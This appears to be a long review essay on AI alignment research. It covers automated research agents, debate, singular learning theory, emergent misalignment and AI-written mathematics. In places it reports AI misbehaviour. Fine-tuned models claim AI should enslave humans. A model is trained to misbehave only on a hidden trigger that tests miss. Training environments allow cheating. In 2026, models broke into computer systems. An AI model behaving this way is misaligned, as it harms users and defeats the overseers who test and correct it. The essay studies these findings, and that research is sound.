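In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked how to detect that a table of data has changed in character since a model was built for it. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference referee would.

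Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

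Both agents could ask a separate AI reviewer for an opinion on their papers, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team collected predictions beforehand and published the reviews, which makes its judgement easier to check.

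A plausible explanation for the success of Chen and colleagues' agents is that they received a score. They learned within about half an hour whether an idea had worked and could drop it if it had not. The other agents received written criticism and had to decide for themselves which objections were fatal and what to try next. A stronger model does not explain the difference, because both studies used the same model for their main experiments.

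But the studies differed in other ways. One reported the best of many attempts against weak competition, while the other judged a single paper by the standard of a leading conference. A fairer comparison would let agents write many papers on the same question and have the authors review the best one, though someone would first have to select it.

Neither study tested the problems that theorists consider hardest. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks could already measure, which they contrast with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) fear that agents working on such problems will produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Undetected errors could lead a company to release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe, whereas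 readers of a failed paper would at least know to keep looking.

Cheap automated research could push the field further towards problems whose solutions can be scored. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If employers give equal credit for results of unequal value, agents will make the easier results more plentiful. Employers could instead leave the easier results to agents and pay people to do the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine those methods. Choosing a benchmark for a property that nobody can yet define would require some of the conceptual work that theorists do.

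### How theorists judge one another's work

Theorists judge research mainly by checking proofs, arguing on forums, awarding prizes and meeting at small conferences. Checking proofs is the most reliable of these methods, because any competent reader can verify each step. But a published proof may not have been checked this closely. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments and does not expect them to verify every line.

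A correct proof, like a benchmark score, applies to the real world only under further assumptions. For example, a theorem might show that an agent with certain preferences will never resist correction. The theorem applies to a real AI system only if that system has those preferences, and the proof gives no evidence that it does.

Peer review is less consistent than it is generally thought to be, for both theory and experiments. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent, since two committees that each accept 25 of 100 papers and disagree about 25 would each reject 12 or 13 of the papers the other accepted.

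There seems to be no similar test of forum votes, theory prizes or conferences such as ILIAD. Forum readers can correct one another quickly and at length, but they see the names and scores on a post, so their votes are not independent. LessWrong also invites readers to review posts at least a year after publication, once the first enthusiasm has passed, but the reviewers of Wentworth's post on streetlighting still disagreed about its value.

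In early 2022, ARC ran a prize for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC's researchers tried to break each proposal by describing how training could succeed while the AI system still reported what people would believe instead of what it knew. This test is demanding but needs no experiment, and a single good counterexample can defeat an idea. But ARC both set the problem and judged the answers, so the results do not show whether other theorists would have picked the same winners.

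Theorists could easily measure their own consistency by giving the same 50 papers to two separate panels. In *Position*, Lotfi and colleagues propose a broader change, in which conferences would rank papers in several ways, such as by novelty and by benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. Conferences would also treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of an important new idea. That might protect theory from reviewers who want higher benchmark scores, but reviewers also disagree about confused work.

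### Measurement as a check on argument

The best case for benchmarks is that arguments about AI can sound equally convincing on both sides. Ren and colleagues present such opposing arguments for most of the areas of safety research they examined. On the sycophancy test, for example, more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion. This is evidence against the argument that more intelligent AI systems will naturally behave better, and it supports a worry that many theorists share.

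Measurement can also separate cases that seem alike in argument, even without a settled definition of intelligence. More capable models were harder to trick with older attacks that altered the wording of a question, as one might expect, but they were, if anything, slightly less resistant to jailbreaks.

Ren and colleagues conclude from such cases that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning safety research, and that measurement should replace it. Their evidence does not support a claim this strong. One member of the team wrote the opposing arguments under headings that called them dubious, so the study did not test predictions that theorists had made. Ren and colleagues also accept that speculation can identify possible failures, and give corrigibility as an example. Without such speculation, researchers would have fewer ideas about what to measure.

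Still, people who use benchmarks have found many of the benchmarks' faults by taking more measurements. Defenders of a theoretical argument can more easily explain away an unwelcome result, especially if the argument concerns only systems that do not yet exist. Soares, who predicted that AI systems' abilities would outrun their good behaviour, could say how large a gap experimenters should already find in current models.

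## What theoretical work on AI alignment has produced

The results of alignment theory are better evidence of whether it has stalled than counts of people and papers, because a dozen theorists might produce a great deal in five years or nothing. Logical induction came out of MIRI's agent foundations programme, and researchers at OpenAI took the idea of debate from the theory of computation. Two newer lines of work apply mathematics from statistics and physics to trained neural networks.

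### Logical induction

Probability theory describes how to reason about an unseen coin toss, but not about an unfinished calculation. Its rules require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Since 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every theorem of arithmetic, a perfectly rational reasoner would have to be certain of all of them, including the value of the 87,653rd digit of π. Real reasoners run out of time, as would an AI system that had to predict what another program, or its own successor, would do.

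*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 30 per cent will buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Each day a slow theorem-prover announces more theorems and the reasoner sets new prices. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days (polynomial time).

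Many properties of good reasoning follow from this one condition. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60 without knowing whether the statement was true, so the prices of a reasoner who meets the criterion must eventually settle. A trader could also profit by buying a share in a statement and a share in its negation whenever the pair cost less than $1, because one of them must pay out $1. The reasoner also learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided there is no fast way to predict the digits.

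The main result is an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all the efficient traders into one, gives each a budget, gives less weight to those further down the list, and then looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. A statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" could make this impossible, because no price would be stable if traders bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

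"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and no program can compute in general how long it will take to become confident of a provable statement. Such a program could determine whether any statement is provable by running the algorithm for that long and checking whether it had assigned the statement a high probability. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for every statement.

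The algorithm also cannot focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer extended the approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), but their agent is an idealisation too. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues left open, as an empirical question, whether a small market of simple traders could handle logical uncertainty well in practice. The AI systems that now do research mathematics are language models, which engineers built without the algorithm.

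### Debate as a form of oversight

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped people could judge a debate on a question too hard for them to answer alone.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, gives a reason to hope that a judge can settle harder problems by hearing two debaters than by hearing one adviser. A judge with one adviser can settle problems in the class called NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes the question of who wins a board game of limited length. To prove that White can force a win, an adviser would have to list White's answer to every possible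 sequence of replies, which would be far too long to read. Two debaters can instead play a single game, and the judge has to check only the final position. If White has a winning strategy, the debater playing White can win whatever the opponent does.

Irving and his colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 89 per cent.

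The 2018 proof assumes that the honest debater has enormous computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras largely removed this assumption in 2023. In their protocol, one debater writes out every step of a long calculation, the other picks a step it says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has exponentially more. The protocol works only if the question breaks down into steps that a person could judge. If the steps involve chance, the answer must also not be too sensitive to small changes in those judgements.

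A dishonest debater can give an argument that must contain an error nobody can find. Suppose the debater claims that a huge number is prime and splits the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each covering a different range of possible factors. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors, so the opponent may know that the claim is false but be unable to say which range contains a factor.

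Prover–estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by the same three researchers, uses probabilities to handle such arguments. The prover divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then chooses one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor and still reject the overall claim. The prover cannot beat these estimates unless it can locate a factor. Arb Research lists the protocol among the year's work on AI oversight.

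The protocol can also reject true claims. If the number really had no factors, the same thousand-part argument would still fail, because its conclusion depends on tiny differences in probability. An honest prover needs an argument that holds despite small errors, and nobody has shown that such an argument exists for every important truth. The guarantees also assume that training produces debaters that play close to optimally, which the theorems cannot establish.

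Experiments partly support debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories that only the debaters could read, and debate raised their accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a wider set of tests that year with AI judges, and found that debate helped most when the debaters had information the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information but was less able, which is closer to the situation of a person overseeing superintelligence. Arb Research also lists a sketch of a safety case based on debate, so at least one of these theories has been used in arguments about whether to release a system.

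### Singular learning theory

Alignment researchers would like to know whether training is likely to produce an honest model or one that only behaves well in tests, since both may fit the same training data. Standard statistics is little help, because its usual results assume that only one setting of a model's parameters is best. In a neural network, many settings give exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network does. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind.

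The theory compares solutions by a quantity called free energy, which for n training examples is approximately

nL + λ log n.

Here L is the solution's average error per example, log is the natural logarithm and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. A learner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, favours the solution with the lowest free energy. The table compares two invented solutions, a simple one with an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a complex one with an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50.

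| Training examples | Free energy of simple solution | Free energy of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 445 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 |

The learner switches from the simple solution to the more accurate one at about 43,000 examples, so its behaviour could change abruptly even though it had only received more data. If the two solutions had the same error, the learner would choose the simple one however many examples there were. More training data of the same kind would therefore not produce an honest model if a deceptive one fitted the data equally well and had a smaller λ.

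The coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of acceptable parameter settings shrinks as the permitted error falls. Take a model with one parameter, w, whose best value is zero. If its error is w², λ is 1/2, and reducing the permitted error by a factor of 10,000 makes the range of acceptable values 100 times narrower. If its error is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and the range becomes only 10 times narrower. In a standard statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be far smaller because of redundancy among parameters. Older learning theory took little account of this redundancy, which may be part of the reason it gave such poor estimates for large networks.

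Lau, Furman and colleagues showed in 2023 how to estimate λ. They start from a trained network, let its parameters move randomly nearby, and measure how much the average error rises. The estimates agreed well with the known values for deep linear networks, a simplified kind for which mathematicians can calculate λ exactly. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then followed the estimate through the training of a small language model with about 3 million parameters. The estimate changed in stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which word tends to follow another, then learned common phrases, and later developed components that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

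These experiments can show that a network is reorganising itself, but researchers have to examine its internals to find out what it has learned. The theory also describes a learner that weighs every possible parameter setting, whereas engineers start from one setting and improve it step by step. Nobody has used λ to tell an honest large model from a deceptive one.

### Belief-state geometry

Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a network must represent to predict a sequence well. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies prediction, gives an answer for sequences produced by a source with hidden states.

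Suppose a machine secretly switches between two coins, with a 10 per cent chance of switching after each toss. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other is fair. An observer who starts with no idea which coin is in use, and then sees heads, should believe there is about a 61 per cent chance that the next toss will use the biased coin. After tails, the chance would be about 23 per cent. The best possible predictor updates this belief after every toss.

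With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. For one such source, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, would contain the same shape if they trained it only to predict the source's next symbol. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle, and the fractal appeared. The fractal was absent at the start of training and became clearer as training went on.

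The researchers also used a source for which different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these beliefs differently, although they had to combine activations from several layers to detect the difference. The network therefore represented more information than it needed to predict the next symbol.

Few theories in alignment have made a prediction this precise before anyone tested it. But the experimenters could calculate the right shape because they had built the data source themselves. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot yet make a similar prediction for a commercial language model. A belief about what comes next is also only part of an agent, and the theory does not explain what it would mean for a network to want something, which was one of agent foundations' original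 questions.

Theorists have continued to produce results, and most of the progress on debate, λ and belief states dates from 2023 or later. But they have not found a method for giving a capable AI system a chosen goal.

### Emergent misalignment

Some of the hardest recent questions for theorists came from an experiment. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. They then asked the model open questions about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

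In comparison experiments, models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so training on code was not itself the cause. A model trained on the same insecure answers also did not become misaligned when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, which ordinary tests would miss.

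One explanation is that the model learned to play a bad character. Alignment theorists had discussed language models as simulators of characters since at least 2022, when a writer known as Janus published an essay on the idea. A team at OpenAI tested something close to it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which Arb Research lists. Using a sparse autoencoder, the team found an entry that was strongly active on text from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made a normal model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. The autoencoder had helped find something nobody had thought to look for, which is the kind of job Google DeepMind's researchers had kept autoencoders for.

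This does not explain why the model starts behaving badly in general when it could learn to do so on one topic. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it during training for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution, behaving badly across topics, fitted the data better than the narrow one for a change of the same size to the model, and random disturbances damaged it less. Researchers in singular learning theory study very similar questions about which of two solutions is simpler, though the theory did not predict this result.

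Arb Research describes a remedy, inoculation prompting, that fits the idea that apparent intention matters. A prompt requests the mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not become more inclined to behave badly in general. The security class in the original experiment worked in much the same way. But nobody can use these explanations to calculate in advance which narrow training will affect a model's wider behaviour, or how much. Anthropic's experiment with 80 training environments that allowed cheating suggests that companies need such a calculation.

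Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he would not have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If a model that learns one bad habit becomes bad in general, its good qualities may also be tied together, which would make them easier to train. Theorists could also read the result less hopefully, as evidence that a small fault in training data can spoil behaviour nobody thought was connected with it.

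### Soares on the neglected problem

In the same 2022 post in which he imagined conversations with other researchers, Soares argued that alignment had lost sight of its central problem. He asked whether each plan, if it succeeded, would show people how to direct a system whose abilities had suddenly spread far beyond its training. His simplest version of the problem is to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms in a regular lattice, but he thought people had basically no idea how to make such a system pursue it reliably. Making AI truthful is harder still, because truth is harder to define.

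By this standard, most of the field's effort went to other problems. Soares expected "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard. He made exceptions for interpretability, Wentworth's attempt to find concepts that any intelligent system would share, and a few theorists whom MIRI supported. He thought that research like theirs, at the pace of the previous decade, would need a century to yield an adequate understanding of minds.

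He put the number of people doing it at three to six, so a century at that pace is 300 to 600 person-years of work. If they could divide the work perfectly, 50 people would finish in 6 to 12 years. Research rarely divides like that, but the figures show how much of his pessimism came from the shortage of people. It is also hard to say that applied work took the field away from this kind of theory, because only a handful of people had ever worked on it.

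Later results count partly against his estimate of the pace. Researchers studying singular learning theory and belief states started with existing mathematics from other disciplines and were testing it on trained networks within a few years. But he was right that progress on other questions would not necessarily help with the diamond problem, which remains unsolved.

Soares's prediction of a sudden spread of abilities is harder to check. No developer has reported one, and although the models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 were capable and badly behaved, their abilities had grown over several generations. Soares wrote that his view predicted little advance evidence beyond what people already had in 2022. The good behaviour of many current models is therefore weak evidence against his view, and the 2026 incidents are weak evidence for it.

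### Aschenbrenner on experiment

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, agreed in 2023 that hardly anyone was working on the central difficulties. But he thought abstract theory was part of the problem. He was very sceptical that decision theory would help, and doubted that ARC's mathematics would, although he admired Christiano's earlier ideas. He wanted researchers to think carefully about which methods might still work on superhuman systems, then test those methods on current models.

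His example was a way to detect whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgement. Collin Burns and colleagues had published it in 2022. They showed a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a pattern in its activations that assigned the two versions probabilities p and q. The pattern had to make

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

as small as possible. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers, and the second is zero when the pattern is certain of one of them. Burns and colleagues hoped that the pattern they found would be the model's knowledge of what was true.

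In December 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. For example, p could be 1 and q could be 0 when a question mentions an animal, with the values swapped when it does not. The formula would then give zero every time, although the pattern has nothing to do with truth. When they added irrelevant words to the ends of the questions, the method often detected those words instead of the right answers.

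A short proof thus explained a weakness in the method that Aschenbrenner had presented as an example for the field to follow. But the proof examined a method that experimenters had built, and experiments showed that the weakness mattered in practice. This supports his objection to theory unconnected to real networks more than it supports a general preference for experiment. Logical induction is the clearest example of the theory he objected to. Research on belief states, by contrast, meets his demand for a test on a trained model.

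His broader claim, that alignment is a machine learning problem, has held up fairly well for failures that researchers can measure. Experimenters discovered emergent misalignment, and AI agents with benchmark scores reduced all ten of the failures Chen and colleagues gave them. But experimenters still borrow most from theorists on the problem he cared about most, how to supervise a system that knows more than its judges.

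### What cheap proofs change

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of them by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

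That figure leaves out the failures. OpenAI made about 17 attempts for each problem it claims to have solved fully, which comes to between $1,700 and $17,000 per problem if every attempt cost the same. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues allow for a human researcher, that would pay for between 11 hours and three weeks of work. If these proofs are right, hard theorems have evidently become much cheaper to prove.

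Many of the mathematical results that OpenAI produced with AI are probably correct. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

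Lean does not check whether the statement it has verified is the one people care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal versions of OpenAI's problems matched the originals. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

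Alignment theorists often have no agreed problem to compare a formal statement with, whereas mathematicians can use one they have understood for decades. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that a major obstacle in their subject was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers listed properties that a good reasoner should have. The hard part was finding one condition that implied so many of those properties. An automated theorem prover would have saved the researchers time only after they had found that condition.

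Other parts of alignment theory do have well-defined questions. Theorists of debate could use such a model to work out which kinds of true claims have arguments that survive small errors, and statisticians could use it to calculate λ for more realistic networks. It might be even more useful for finding mistakes. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 were counterexamples, and refuting a false conjecture quickly can keep a theorist from spending a year trying to prove it.

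Understanding the proofs takes additional work. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. He said that the result had spared him technical difficulties in his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it without understanding the proof, but an alignment theorist usually wants to know why a guarantee holds, because the next AI system may not satisfy the same assumptions. Perhaps a few dozen people work on the subject, and many correct but unreadable papers could take up much of their time.

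Humans may not always be the ones who state the right problem. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of its questions itself, because they were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. If the suspicion is right, theorists could give a similar model an informal alignment problem, such as what it means for a network to have a goal, and ask for definitions instead of proofs. They would still have to decide which definition captured what they meant.
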